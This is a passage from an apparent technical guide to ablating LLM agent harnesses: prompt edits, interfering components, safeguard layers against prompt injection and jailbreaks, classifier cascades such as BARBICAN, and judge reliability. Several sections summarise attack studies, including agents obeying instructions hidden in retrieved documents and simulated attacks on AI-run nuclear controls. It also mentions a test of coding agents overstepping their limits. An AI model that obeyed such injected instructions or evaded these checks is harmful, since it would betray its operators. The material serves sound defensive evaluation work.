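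The same ablation on the original evaluations would probably have found nothing, because those evaluations had already failed to detect the new prompt's effect. The broader suite revealed the problem, and the ablation identified the line responsible. That line may not be the whole cause, since Anthropic says it caused the problem in combination with other prompt changes. Removing one line shows its effect alongside the rest of the current prompt, so a team has to remove lines in pairs to find out which others contributed.

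Switching off the new feature would have revealed the bug in the second change only in a test where someone resumed an old session. For the refund agent, the equivalent is a customer who describes a cracked kettle and replies 90 minutes later. A test can cover this by moving a simulated clock forward, but someone has to think of testing a delayed reply.

For the change in reasoning effort, Anthropic already had the comparison an ablation provides. It could measure the loss in quality and the gain in speed, but it couldn't determine from those measurements whether users would prefer quality or speed.

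Anthropic's process changes address each of these gaps:

- **Prompt edits:** every change to the system prompt now goes through a broad suite of evaluations for each model, and Anthropic continues to ablate individual lines. New tools make prompt changes easier to review, and instructions meant for one model should apply only to that model.
- **Staff use:** more employees will use exactly the same version as the public.
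- **Releases:** any change that might reduce intelligence will get a longer trial period, a broader set of evaluations and a gradual rollout.
- **Code review:** Anthropic is giving its automated reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. When it retested the reviewer on the faulty change with all the relevant code available, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

### Components that interfere with each other

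One-at-a-time tests can also miss that a harness has too many components. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common agent components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on questions that require combining several facts, the full set scored 0.177 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing one component made little difference in two cases, with the score rising to 0.181 without self-reflection and falling to 0.170 without memory. Removing everything except the tools raised the score to 0.233.

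The Shapley values show the same pattern. Tools had a value of +0.177 and planning had a value of −0.029, so on average planning made the agent worse. On a set of math problems, the agent did best with tools, reasoning and reflection, getting 43% correct, compared with 24% with all components and 22% with tools alone.

Liu reports that in every setting some smaller combination matched or beat the full set. This is partly because there are 31 smaller combinations. Liu tested most of them on only 100 questions, so the highest-scoring one would usually beat the full set by chance even if all were equally good. The advantage of tools alone on the fact-combining questions has better support. Liu repeated that comparison with ten random seeds, and the advantage remained significant, though only just (p = 0.046), after excluding the seed that had first suggested it.

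The interference also depends on the model. Adding reflection to an agent that already had tools lowered the small Llama model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 in one run, but raised a larger Llama model's score from 0.369 to 0.441. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the combinations Liu tested all scored between 0.395 and 0.398, so the extra components made almost no difference.

*Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) ablated four parts of an agent's prompt and found that one accounted for essentially all the benefit. The parts that described a persona or an output format added nothing, perhaps because they restated what the model already did.

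A result like this may no longer hold when the model changes. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that Anthropic made the cut because its Fable 5 models work better with fewer instructions and examples. Earlier models had needed longer prompts as they got better at following them. The shop should repeat its prompt ablations whenever it switches models, since a sentence that prevented mistakes in the old model may restrict the new one.

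### Which safeguard stops which attack

For safeguards, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their aim. Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, tested three kinds of safeguard for systems of one or more agents:

- **Local checks** use a model to inspect what enters a single agent and which tools it tries to call.
- **Code checks** enforce fixed rules about which agents may exchange messages, in what format and with what capabilities.
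- **Semantic checks** use a model to compare messages with a written description of each agent's role.

They ran all eight combinations on 6,615 attack cases from six benchmarks, with GPT-5.6 Terra as the agent:

| Local checks | Code checks | Semantic checks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | 27.1% |
| On | Off | Off | 7.8% |
| Off | On | Off | 26.4% |
| Off | Off | On | 21.7% |
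| On | On | Off | 7.7% |
| On | Off | On | 5.1% |
| Off | On | On | 22.0% |
| On | On | On | 4.8% |

These rates are enough to calculate each layer's credit, in percentage points of attack success prevented:

| Method | Local | Code | Semantic | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one | 17.2 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 20.4 |
| Add one | 19.3 | 0.7 | 5.4 | 25.4 |
| Shapley value | 18.05 | 0.30 | 3.95 | 22.3 |

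All three methods rank the layers in the same order, but only the Shapley values add up to the actual reduction of 22.3 points. The credit for code checks is within the margin of error.

The totals overstate the advantage of local checks. About 35% of the attack cases come from OverThink, a benchmark that tries to make a model waste effort on irrelevant problems. Kachuee and colleagues installed no code or semantic checks for that benchmark, so only local checks could help. Without those cases, local checks alone reduce attack success from 23.0% to 12.1%, and semantic checks alone reduce it to 14.7%.

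Results differ even more between individual benchmarks. On Agent Security Bench, which tests single agents, attacks succeeded 44.6% of the time with no safeguards, 15.0% with local checks alone and 36.6% with semantic checks alone. On ACIArena, where harmful instructions spread between agents, local checks alone lowered the rate only from 24.0% to 23.8%, while semantic checks alone halved it to 12.0%. A team should weight such results by the attacks it expects to face.

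Transcripts from the experiment show what gets through when each layer is missing:

| Missing layer | Typical failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local checks | The agent obeys an instruction hidden in material it reads | A retrieved document tells it to solve an unrelated problem |
| Semantic checks | An agent uses a permitted action for an unauthorized purpose | A request about one student's quiz grows into a request for every student's records |
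| Code checks | A message breaks an explicit rule | An agent sends a web address that the policy forbids |

Code checks contributed little because most of the attacks used permitted routes and valid formats. But the checks use almost no resources, and they would matter more for the refund agent because code can enforce rules like "never refund more than the customer paid".

An ablation of safeguards should also include harmless tasks, because otherwise a layer that blocked everything would score highest. The full set of safeguards reduced success on harmless tasks from 50.0% to 48.4%. In one case, a semantic check blocked a request that contained only authorized information. The published ablation covers only attack success, so it doesn't show how much each layer contributed to that drop.

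### Safeguards that help one model and not another

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a nuclear control room run by five AI operators. An attack succeeds if the plant loses any of six critical safety functions, such as cooling the reactor core, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

The simulator has ten switchable layers, including a check on who sent a message, a rule that two operators must approve major actions, a lock that prevents anyone from silencing certain alarms, and a limit on how often one sender can write. The tenth layer turns on the other nine. A separate safety advisor, also an AI model, has four modes: absent, advice only, a veto that the senior operator can override, and a veto that nobody can override.

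Nine layers and four advisor modes allow up to 2,048 combinations, but not all are valid. Several layers need another layer's classification of an action, and the simulator won't start if a required layer is off. Lee and colleagues tested four combinations, with all the layers on or off and the advisor either absent or giving advice only. They ran each one in normal operation and during a simulated coolant leak, with about 72 attack sessions per model each time. The table gives the share of sessions in which the plant lost a safety function.

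| Layers | Advisor | GPT-5.4 mini, normal | GPT-5.4 mini, leak | Claude Haiku 4.5, normal | Claude Haiku 4.5, leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Absent | 26.4% | 23.6% | 38.2% | 40.8% |
| Off | Advice | 18.1% | 40.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| On | Absent | 20.8% | 29.2% | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| On | Advice | 1.4% | 29.2% | 43.1% | 33.3% |

With GPT-5.4 mini in normal operation, the advisor alone reduced attack success by 8.3 points and the layers alone reduced it by 5.6, but together they reduced it by 25. This resembles the partners in the shop example, where an add-one test understates each one's effect. With Claude Haiku 4.5, each defense alone reduced attack success by 4.9 points, but the two together increased it by 4.9.

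Lee and colleagues found a possible reason in the logs. The advisor used the same model as the operators, and the Claude advisor approved many requests that the GPT advisor had opposed, in which people falsely claimed authority. They also suggest that the layers respond only to clearly structured actions, and that Claude more often wrote its harmful instructions as ordinary prose.

Most of these differences are uncertain, because with 72 sessions per combination, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 10 percentage points. The fall from 20.8% to 1.4% (from 15 lost plants to 1) when the GPT team gained an advisor is too large to dismiss, but even there, the extra benefit from combining the two defenses could be due to chance. The models also faced different attacks, because the attacker wrote new messages for each one. When Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 recorded sessions against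 both models, Claude lost a safety function less often than GPT (8.7% compared with 11.4%), the reverse of their overall ranking in the first experiment.

Comparing sessions that have all the layers with sessions that have none also can't show what any single layer does. Attempts to hide one type of pressure alarm succeeded in fewer than 15% of sessions with either model, and Lee and colleagues credit the alarm lock. But the lock was off in half of the sessions used to calculate that figure. To support their explanation, they would have to repeat those attacks with only the lock switched off.

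### A rate limit that hid other weaknesses

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, used an add-one design with four versions of a simple test server. The first had no defenses, the second had only a filter that refused messages containing known attack phrases, and the third had only usage limits, including a maximum of five requests per second. The fourth had both defenses, plus a login for the list of tools and a filter for passwords and personal data. A scanner sent each version the same 17 kinds of test attack and counted the signs of weakness it found.

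| Weakness | No defenses | Phrase filter only | Usage limits only | All defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaks of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tools open to anyone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaks of the system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited use | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros under "usage limits only" are misleading. Nothing in that version could recognize a jailbreak or a leak. The scanner sent its attacks so quickly that the server rejected many of them for exceeding the rate limit, so those attacks never tested the agent. When Maiorano sent a larger set of attacks slowly enough to stay under the limit, the usage limits blocked none of them. A company that later raised the limit for its best customers could expose a leak that had appeared fixed in its tests.

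The rate limit could also distort a remove-one test. If Maiorano had removed the phrase filter from the fully defended server, the rate limit would probably have kept the jailbreak count at zero, making the filter look useless.

The filter's results of zero also call for caution, because in the larger set it blocked only 20% of jailbreaks, and only 5% after a language model reworded them. Maiorano acknowledges that adding one group of defenses at a time can't separate the defenses' individual effects from their interactions, which would require testing every combination.

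### Planning an ablation for the refund agent

Logs can reduce the amount of testing needed. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) sorts attacks into four outcomes: the model refuses, the model starts and then stops itself, the surrounding software blocks the action, or the attack succeeds. This shows which layer made the decision, but not whether another layer would have made the same one. With the shop's two duplicates, the logs would attribute all 90 refunds to whichever layer ran first.

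MAS-Guard also has a shadow mode, which records what each safeguard would have decided but lets the action continue. If the shop ran both duplicates in shadow mode in a test environment, it would see that they flag the same 90 requests. But a shadow run can't show how the agent would respond to a real block, for example by asking for a smaller refund. Switching a layer off has a related problem, because it can change what the remaining layers receive.

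The shop's input filter, refund check and judge have eight combinations, so the team can test them all. Running 200 scenarios on each combination at 5 cents per run costs $80. A system with ten layers would have 1,024 combinations, but testing the full system, then removing each layer and each pair of layers, takes only 56. That would reveal any two layers that catch the same failures, though it could still miss a group of three that do.

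## Switching a layer off compared with fixing its answer

When the shop's team switches off the judge that approves replies, the harness still has to handle the drafted replies. It could send them all, hold them all back or pass them to a simpler check, and each choice gives a different ablation result. Abasıkeleş Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, argue that ablations of layered defenses usually leave this choice unstated, so readers can't tell what a layer contributed. They recommend a second test, in which the layer stays in place but always gives the same answer.

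### A reviewer that sees only suspicious claims

Suppose a shop uses a model to review refund claims before paying them. To save money, the shop sends the model only the claims that a set of rules marks as suspicious. In a test of 1,000 claims, the rules mark 100, of which 90 are fraudulent.

The shop refuses any claim the reviewer calls fraudulent. It pays a claim the reviewer calls genuine only if the claim is under $50 and comes from an account more than a year old. Of the 100 claims, 8 meet both of these conditions, and 6 of those 8 are fraudulent. The reviewer currently calls 2 of the 8 genuine, and one of those 2 is fraudulent.

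| Test | Claims paid, out of 100 | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer working normally | 2 | – |
| Off, and the shop pays every marked claim | 100 | 98 |
| Off, and the shop refuses every marked claim | 0 | 2 |
| Off, and the shop falls back on a rule that pays anything under $50 | 30 | 28 |
| On, but the answer is always "genuine" | 8 | 6 |
| On, but the answer is always "fraudulent" | 0 | 2 |

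The three ways of switching the reviewer off result in 98, 2 and 28 fraudulent payments. If "off" means paying, the reviewer seems to prevent 89 fraudulent payments, but the shop's other conditions would have stopped most of those anyway.

One fixed answer changes 6 decisions and the other changes 2, which together make up the 8 claims the reviewer can influence. The shop refuses the other 92 whatever the reviewer's verdict. A reviewer that always answered "fraudulent" would get 6 of the 8 right, so even a perfect reviewer would add only 2 correct decisions. The current reviewer also gets 6 right.

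### Four ways to test a layer

Abasıkeleş Turgut and Gümüş distinguish four operations:

- **Deletion** switches the layer off, so its inputs go elsewhere.
- **Substitution** runs the layer as usual but replaces its answer with a constant.
- **Repair** corrects a fault inside the layer and changes nothing else.
- **Transplant** puts a different, already tested component in the layer's place and keeps the rules around it.

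Deletion removes the layer's verdicts and everything that exists only because of the layer, such as the rule that picks its inputs and the rule for cases where it gives no answer. Substitution replaces only the verdicts and keeps those rules, so any change in the results must come from the verdicts. Repair and transplant show whether better verdicts would improve the system.

In a team of agents that read each other's messages, deleting one agent changes what the later agents read, which biases the estimate of that agent's effect. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Trace Is the State* that running more trials doesn't reduce this bias. Their method instead replaces a single message with another that the same agent might have written, then continues the run from there. This avoids the bias if the recording contains everything that affects the later steps.

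A substituted answer can cause problems of its own. Researchers who study the internal parts of neural networks often replace a part's output with zero. This removes information, but it can also feed false information to the parts that follow, which Li and Janson (2024) call "spoofing" in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They instead searched for the constant that did the least damage. On a sentence-completion task with the small model GPT-2, the median part's measured effect was 11.1% of the effect measured using zero.

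Spoofing is a minor concern for a layer that answers yes or no, because the system already handles both answers. A layer that rewrites text needs more care. If the shop replaced a summary of the customer's order with an empty string, the agent might fail because it handles blank input badly.

Abasıkeleş Turgut and Gümüş examined evaluations of 19 layered defenses, a sample rather than a systematic survey. Sixteen of the evaluations measured contributions by removing or isolating components. None of the 19 tested a layer with its answer held constant or reported what share of a layer's inputs were attacks.

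Only one of the papers, *ADR* (2026), states where a removed layer's inputs went. It describes Uber's system for detecting attacks on its employees' AI agents. A quick triage step clears sessions that look harmless and passes the rest to a slower reasoning agent. With triage removed, every session went to the reasoning agent. Recall, the share of attacks caught, rose from 66.7% to 80.5%, but the cost per task rose by 29% and false alarms rose from zero to two. Because the paper states where the sessions went, a reader can see that triage saves money but misses some attacks.

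### The releasable set and its bound

The shop example follows a general rule. Let B, the layer's band, be the set of inputs that reach the layer. Let A, the releasable set, be the inputs in B that the system would let through if the layer labelled them benign. Abasıkeleş Turgut and Gümüş call A the admissible set. It contains A_ben harmless inputs and A_mal attacks.

Assume that a verdict of "malicious" always blocks the input and that a verdict on one input has no effect on any other. Then:

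1. The system blocks every input in B that is outside A, whatever the layer's verdict. The layer can therefore change at most |A| decisions.
2. A constant verdict of "malicious" blocks all of A, so its only mistakes there are the harmless inputs, A_ben.
3. A constant verdict of "benign" releases all of A, so its only mistakes there are the attacks, A_mal.
4. A perfect layer makes no mistakes on A. Its largest possible gain over the better constant is therefore

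min( |A_ben|, |A_mal| )

For the shop's reviewer, this is 2, the smaller of 2 and 6. The formula limits only the gain. A reviewer could still do worse than either constant, for example by getting all 8 claims wrong.

The harmless part of A can be small for two reasons, both of which apply in the shop. Earlier layers may have already cleared most harmless inputs, so almost everything left in the band is an attack. Or the rules after the layer may be so strict that a benign verdict rarely leads to a release.

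### The BARBICAN experiment

Abasıkeleş Turgut and Gümüş tested the argument on BARBICAN, a gateway that their research group built to check requests before they reach an agent's tools. BARBICAN first uses fixed rules to detect known attack phrases, then uses a language model to compare the request's meaning with stored examples. If the score is borderline, the request goes to the arbitrator, a small neural classifier. BARBICAN blocks any request that remains unresolved, with one exception described below.

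The test used 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. BARBICAN caught 80.7% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 4.2% of the harmless prompts. Both figures exactly matched its earlier recorded results. The arbitrator received 7,453 prompts, and 96.8% of them were attacks, so they were not really borderline cases.

Deleting the arbitrator changed 12, 135 or 674 decisions, depending on what "off" meant. The figure was 12 if BARBICAN blocked everything the arbitrator would have judged. The other two figures depend on where the inputs went and on how to count a status called allow_limited. Despite its name, this status lets a request run without restriction. BARBICAN gives it to some unresolved requests when the remaining evidence of an attack is weak.

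Substitution gave a much clearer result. With the arbitrator's verdict fixed at "benign", 152 of its inputs got through, all of them attacks. Twelve of these also got through normally. The arbitrator's verdicts could therefore affect at most 0.6% of BARBICAN's decisions. None of those decisions involved a harmless prompt, so no classifier in that position could do better than one that always answered "malicious".

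The arbitrator could be repaired because the fault was a wrong setting, which split its input into the wrong tokens and turned one 29-token text into 51 tokens. A classifier's AUC is the chance that it rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Correcting the setting raised the arbitrator's AUC over all the prompts from 0.39 to 0.86, but BARBICAN as a whole got slightly worse, letting through 53 of the arbitrator's inputs instead of 12, all of them attacks. The repaired classifier called more inputs benign, and 93% of the inputs in this band were attacks.

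**Transplant** tested whether a much stronger classifier would help. Prompt Guard 2, a public model from Meta, had an AUC of 0.92 on the arbitrator's inputs, compared with 0.37 for the original, but it changed only 16 decisions. It correctly classified 202 prompts as harmless, but BARBICAN still blocked all of them. Putting the same classifier in the earlier layer that compares meanings changed 1,015 decisions, raised recall to 81.3% and cut false alarms to 3.7%.

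Switching to a second computer accidentally led to the same conclusion. Rounding differences reversed 166 of the arbitrator's verdicts but changed only 2 of the 25,000 final decisions.

The share of attacks in the band is high partly because half the prompts in the test suite are attacks. About 58% of the attacks reached the arbitrator, compared with 1.9% of the harmless prompts. If attacks made up only 1% of traffic, the same rates would mean that about 24% of the prompts in the band were attacks.

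But a more balanced band would not have been enough. The researchers also tried an independent set of 2,003 inputs, in which 44% of those reaching the arbitrator were attacks. Prompt Guard 2 correctly classified 114 inputs in that band as harmless, but BARBICAN still blocked all of them. The researchers would have to loosen the release rules before a better arbitrator could help.

### Cascades in which the layer's quality matters

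For comparison, the researchers simulated a second cascade from public classifiers, with Llama Guard 3 as the last layer, and ran it on the same 25,000 prompts.

| | BARBICAN | Public cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs reaching the last layer | 7,453 | 3,541 |
| Share that are attacks | 96.8% | 47.8% |
| Releasable inputs | 152 | 2,009 |
| Releasable inputs that are harmless | 0 | 1,231 |
| Largest possible gain over the better constant | 0 | 778 |
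| Actual gain over the better constant | −12 | 519 |

Llama Guard 3 achieved two-thirds of the possible gain, so the last layer is well worth having in this cascade. Deleting the layer was also less misleading than in BARBICAN, because the results covered a much narrower range. Letting its inputs through changed 2,253 decisions, and blocking them changed 1,288.

A good classifier can still do badly in a good position if its threshold doesn't suit the inputs it receives there. ProtectAI's classifier separated the two kinds of input as well as Llama Guard 3 did, but as a replacement it made 289 decisions worse and only 178 better. The researchers had set its threshold for all traffic, and the last layer sees an unusual part of that traffic. Llama Guard 3 had the same problem when they moved the band to contain more attacks. With a fixed threshold, it did worse than a constant answer once attacks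 made up somewhere between 74% and 88% of the band, depending on the release rule.

Some deployed systems route inputs so that the later layer has real influence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense against jailbreaks at Anthropic. A classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes about 10% to a more accurate one, which can clear them. Since most traffic is harmless, most of that 10% must be too, so the second classifier has many harmless exchanges to clear. If a deletion test removed it and blocked the exchanges it would have received, about one exchange in ten would be refused. Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to approve an agent's actions, with a fast filter first and step-by-step reasoning only for the actions it flags.

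*SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a later layer has less influence. Its language-model filter runs only after a text matches a known attack pattern. Abasıkeleş Turgut and Gümüş read the code and found that the match alone marks the text as an attack, so the model's verdict can't change it. The model also removes suspicious instructions before the agent reads the text, which may be useful, but a count of detections would not measure that.

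If every layer sees every input, switching one off gives a correct count of what it alone catches. That count can still make a layer look more useful than it is. In LLM Guard, an open-source set of scanners that works this way, the scanner for computer code flagged 142 attacks that no other scanner did. It also flagged 143 harmless inputs that the others did not, because it was reacting to the type of document.

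### A gate that tests the layer against fixed and random answers

Abasıkeleş Turgut and Gümüş turn substitution into an automatic check for continuous integration. It borrows from mutation testing, treating each fixed or random set of verdicts as a mutant that the test suite should be able to tell from the real layer. The gate works as follows:

1. **Run the suite twice**, once normally and once with the layer's verdict fixed at "benign". The layer's inputs that get through in the fixed run are the releasable set.
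2. **Calculate the result for "malicious"** by counting every input in the band as blocked. This needs no third run.
3. **Report the numbers:** the size of the band, the share of attacks in it, and how many releasable inputs are harmless and how many are attacks.
4. **Compare the layer with each constant**, applying McNemar's test to the decisions that differ. The gate raises a flag unless the layer is significantly better than both. Because there are two comparisons, each uses half the chosen error rate, such as 2.5% instead of 5%.
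5. **Compare the layer with random verdicts**, if at least 25 releasable inputs are harmless. The gate tries many random sets, such as 100. It raises a flag if fewer than 95% of them are significantly worse than the layer, or if more than 5% are significantly better.
6. **Fail the build** if there is any flag, unless the team has declared the layer redundant.

The random sets should take almost no extra computation. The first two steps show what happens to each input under either verdict, so a program can work out the result of any mixture without running the system again.

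The shop's reviewer would fail this gate. Compared with "always fraudulent", it makes one decision better and one worse. Compared with "always genuine", it makes five better and one worse, which gives a p-value of about 0.22. The gate would skip the random verdicts because only 2 releasable claims are genuine.

The reviewer may still be useful. To beat a constant answer at the 2.5% level, a layer must differ from it on at least seven decisions and be right on all of them. The shop's suite has only 8 releasable claims, so even a perfect reviewer would fail to beat "always fraudulent". The team should first add genuine claims that meet the conditions for payment but that the rules mark as suspicious, then rerun the gate.

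### Comparing three checks on deliberate faults

The researchers tested the gate on 90 versions of the public cascade, which differed in the band, the release rule and the last classifier. They used some of these to choose the minimum of 25 harmless inputs and reported results for the other 42. In each version, they introduced four faults, one at a time:

- **Reversed scores:** the classifier rates the most suspicious inputs as the least suspicious.
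- **Noisy scores:** random noise replaces four-fifths of the information in the classifier's ranking.
- **Closed release rule:** the classifier works, but its benign verdicts no longer release anything.
- **Shifted threshold:** the classifier starts to block far more harmless inputs.

The gate was compared with two simpler checks. The regression check tests whether decisions are significantly worse than those of a known good version. The component monitor measures the classifier's AUC on its own inputs and raises a flag if the AUC drops below 0.6 or falls by at least 0.05.

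| Fault | Caught by the gate, out of 42 | Caught by the regression check | Caught by the component monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed scores | 31 | 31 | 36 |
| Noisy scores | 29 | 32 | 36 |
| Closed release rule | 42 | 20 | 0 |
| Shifted threshold | 8 | 15 | 0 |

The component monitor is the best and most direct check for a damaged classifier. It can't detect a closed release rule, because the classifier hasn't changed. The regression check misses that fault when the band contains few harmless inputs, since few decisions then get worse. The gate catches it every time because the releasable set becomes empty.

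The gate missed about half of the 15 threshold shifts that made the system significantly worse. In those cases the layer had deteriorated but still beat both constants. A team that can run all three checks should do so.

Abasıkeleş Turgut and Gümüş report no false alarms, but their definition makes this easier. They count a false alarm only if the gate flags a healthy layer that significantly beats both constants. Such a layer passes step 4 automatically, so only the random verdicts in step 5 could cause a false alarm. The gate flagged 25 of the 42 healthy versions. Those flags may be correct, but a team that adopts the gate should expect to spend time deciding which of its layers are redundant on purpose.

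### Six past versions of BARBICAN

The researchers also ran the gate on six versions from BARBICAN's history. The first two behaved identically, so they share a row here.

| Version | Attacks in the band | Releasable inputs | Harmless ones among them | Gate's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2: stored examples include test prompts | 60.5% | 4,735 | 3,309 | Not significantly better than "always benign" |
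| 3: tokenizer fault appears | 60.5% | 4,735 | 3,309 | Worse than "always benign", no better than random |
| 4: test prompts removed | 96.8% | 147 | 0 | No better than "always malicious" |
| 5: the version in the main experiment | 96.8% | 151 | 0 | No better than "always malicious" |
| 6: tokenizer fault corrected | 96.8% | 151 | 0 | No better than "always malicious" |

In the early versions, developers had copied test prompts into the memory that BARBICAN uses to recognize attacks. Removing them was clearly right, and false alarms fell from 64.5% to 4.2%. But afterward, no harmless input could benefit from the arbitrator's verdict. The tokenizer fault remained but no longer showed in BARBICAN's overall results.

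The component monitor would have caught the fault, because the arbitrator's AUC on its band fell from 0.80 to between 0.37 and 0.55 in the three faulty versions, then returned to 0.79 after the correction. The gate added the finding that the correction would not help users.

The old classifier files were not in the project's repository, so all six versions ran with the classifier from the main experiment. The table therefore can't show exactly what the gate would have reported at the time.

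### Layers that warn instead of block

Some layers only warn the agent, rather than blocking it, and the agent then decides what to do. Suppose the shop adds a monitor that detects a failed payment, warns the refund agent and gives it a tool for checking the payment's status. If more refunds then succeed, either the detection or the new tool could be responsible.

Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, reviewed comparisons of this kind, including 33 in which researchers replaced a decision-making component and measured completed tasks. The researchers documented in only nine of the 33 that everything after the component's decision, such as the information or tools it gave the agent, had stayed the same.

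One recommendation is to compare a detector with another trigger, such as a warning at every step or at random moments, while keeping the content of the warning the same. Comparing it with no warnings isn't enough, because the recovery tool is then never used.

Their main example is a study called Outcome Monitors, in which agents completed more tasks after researchers added warnings and recovery information to the workflow. Moving the same number of warnings to other moments hardly changed the results. Correct timing added 0.88 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.39 to 6.14. Zhang and Chang therefore credit the measurable gain to the recovery information. The interval is wide, so timing could still make a difference of several points.

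### How far the BARBICAN results apply

The bound follows from arithmetic and holds for any system that meets its assumptions. How often real layers have such small releasable sets is much less certain. Abasıkeleş Turgut and Gümüş developed BARBICAN and chose which tests to run on it, although they have released the records of every run. They found a similar pattern in an earlier gateway, where the model's verdict and a constant one led to different decisions in 136 cases and the model was right in 66. But that gateway also came from their group, and the public cascade is a simulation.

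About 82% of the 25,000 prompts came from the project's own generator, and some of BARBICAN's rules target patterns that the generator produces. On the independent set, BARBICAN caught only 31.2% of attacks and wrongly blocked 18.0% of harmless inputs, while Prompt Guard 2 on its own caught 78.2% and wrongly blocked 16.9%. Because BARBICAN did worse than one of its possible components, it may not be typical of well-designed defenses.

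The gate also assumes that no state carries over from one input to the next. BARBICAN breaks this assumption slightly, because one of its rules becomes stricter toward any user who has had more than 62.5% of their requests stopped. The rule never applied in the normal run, and it changed at most one decision in the other tests of the arbitrator. Carried-over state could matter more if the shop froze an account after three refused claims. An "always fraudulent" reviewer would then freeze accounts and change the outcome of later claims, so the team would have to run that version in full instead of calculating its result.

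Agents also carry state within a single conversation, so a refusal can lead an agent to make a request that it didn't make in the normal run. Cut-point replay avoids this by keeping the agent's requests fixed, but, like shadow mode, it can't show how the agent responds to a real block.

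## How far a judge's scores can be trusted

The shop's judge passes or fails each reply the refund agent drafts. If it passes 86% of them, the true share of good replies could be higher or lower, because the judge sometimes fails good replies and passes bad ones. To measure these errors, people have to label a sample of replies and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts.

### Ninety percent agreement, nothing caught

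Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, studied how often language models refuse to help someone gain power or take it from others. One judge graded 495,936 responses on whether the model refused and whether the response was harmful. To check the judge, people labeled 60 of the responses. Most annotators marked 6 of the 60 as harmful, and the judge marked none. Four measures describe this result:

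- **Agreement** is the share of items on which the judge and the people give the same label. Here it is 54 of 60, or 90%.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of items with a given label, according to people, that also get it from the judge. For "harmful", it is 0 of 6.
- **Specificity** is the share of items without the label, according to people, that the judge also leaves without it. Here it is 54 of 54, or 100%.
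- **Cohen's kappa** compares the agreement with what chance would produce, given how often each side uses each label. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The formula for kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. People chose "not harmful" 90% of the time and the judge chose it every time, so p_e is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.9. That equals the observed agreement, so kappa is zero.

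The same judge was much better at recognizing refusals, although its agreement with people was slightly lower:

| | Refusal | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Items with the label, according to people | 28 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Agreement | 88% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 93% | 0% |
| Specificity | 84% | 100% |
| Kappa, judge and people | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Kappa between annotators | 0.62 | 0.42 |

Martorell and colleagues therefore published the refusal rates and left out the harm rates. That was the right decision, though six harmful items are too few to show that the judge never detects harm. A judge that detected 39% of harmful responses would miss all six about one time in 20. The question may also have been unclear, since the annotators often disagreed with each other about it.

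Kappa can be hard to interpret when a label is rare. Suppose the judge and the shop's staff each mark one of 100 replies as rude, but not the same one. They agree on the other 98, yet kappa is −0.01. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their limits, reports a kappa of 0.85 for one judge on violations that involve reading files, and −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds of violation. It attributes the low values mainly to rarity, but a judge that misses every case could also produce them.

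Some researchers use other measures for this reason. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports PABAK, which for two labels is twice the agreement minus one. PowerBench's harm check would score 0.80 on this measure, which looks respectable even though the judge caught nothing. Sensitivity and specificity are harder to misread when each is reported with the number of items behind it.

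### Consistent but wrong

A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict each time it sees the same item, and valid if its verdicts are right. A judge that fails every reply without an apology is consistent, but it will fail many good replies.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges across about 541,000 judgments. In one benchmark, MT-Bench, the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. A small model, Qwen 3 8B, was the most consistent judge, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, it changed its verdict on 19% of the pairs. On the harder JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, it did so on 37%, and its kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.29. A team that chose the judge with the most consistent scores on repeated items would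 therefore have picked one of the least accurate.

Norman and colleagues also report that raw agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge, and they attribute the gap to chance. Chance probably explains only a small part of it, because they left out ties when they calculated agreement but included them in kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had an agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51. If chance agreement is about one third, as they assume, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77, so the ties must account for most of the difference.

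A judge's rank also depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The shop therefore has to test candidate judges on its own replies instead of choosing one from a public ranking. The researchers turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so a judge that reasons before answering may do better.

Norman and colleagues recommend five checks before using a judge:

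1. Report kappa alongside agreement.
2. Swap the order of the answers.
3. Repeat the test at least three times without stored responses.
4. Use at least two kinds of benchmark.
5. If consistency is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The team can test the shop's judge by making small edits to replies, since it reads one reply at a time and there is no order to swap. The verdict should stay the same when the customer's name changes, but reverse when a promised refund changes from $38 to $48.

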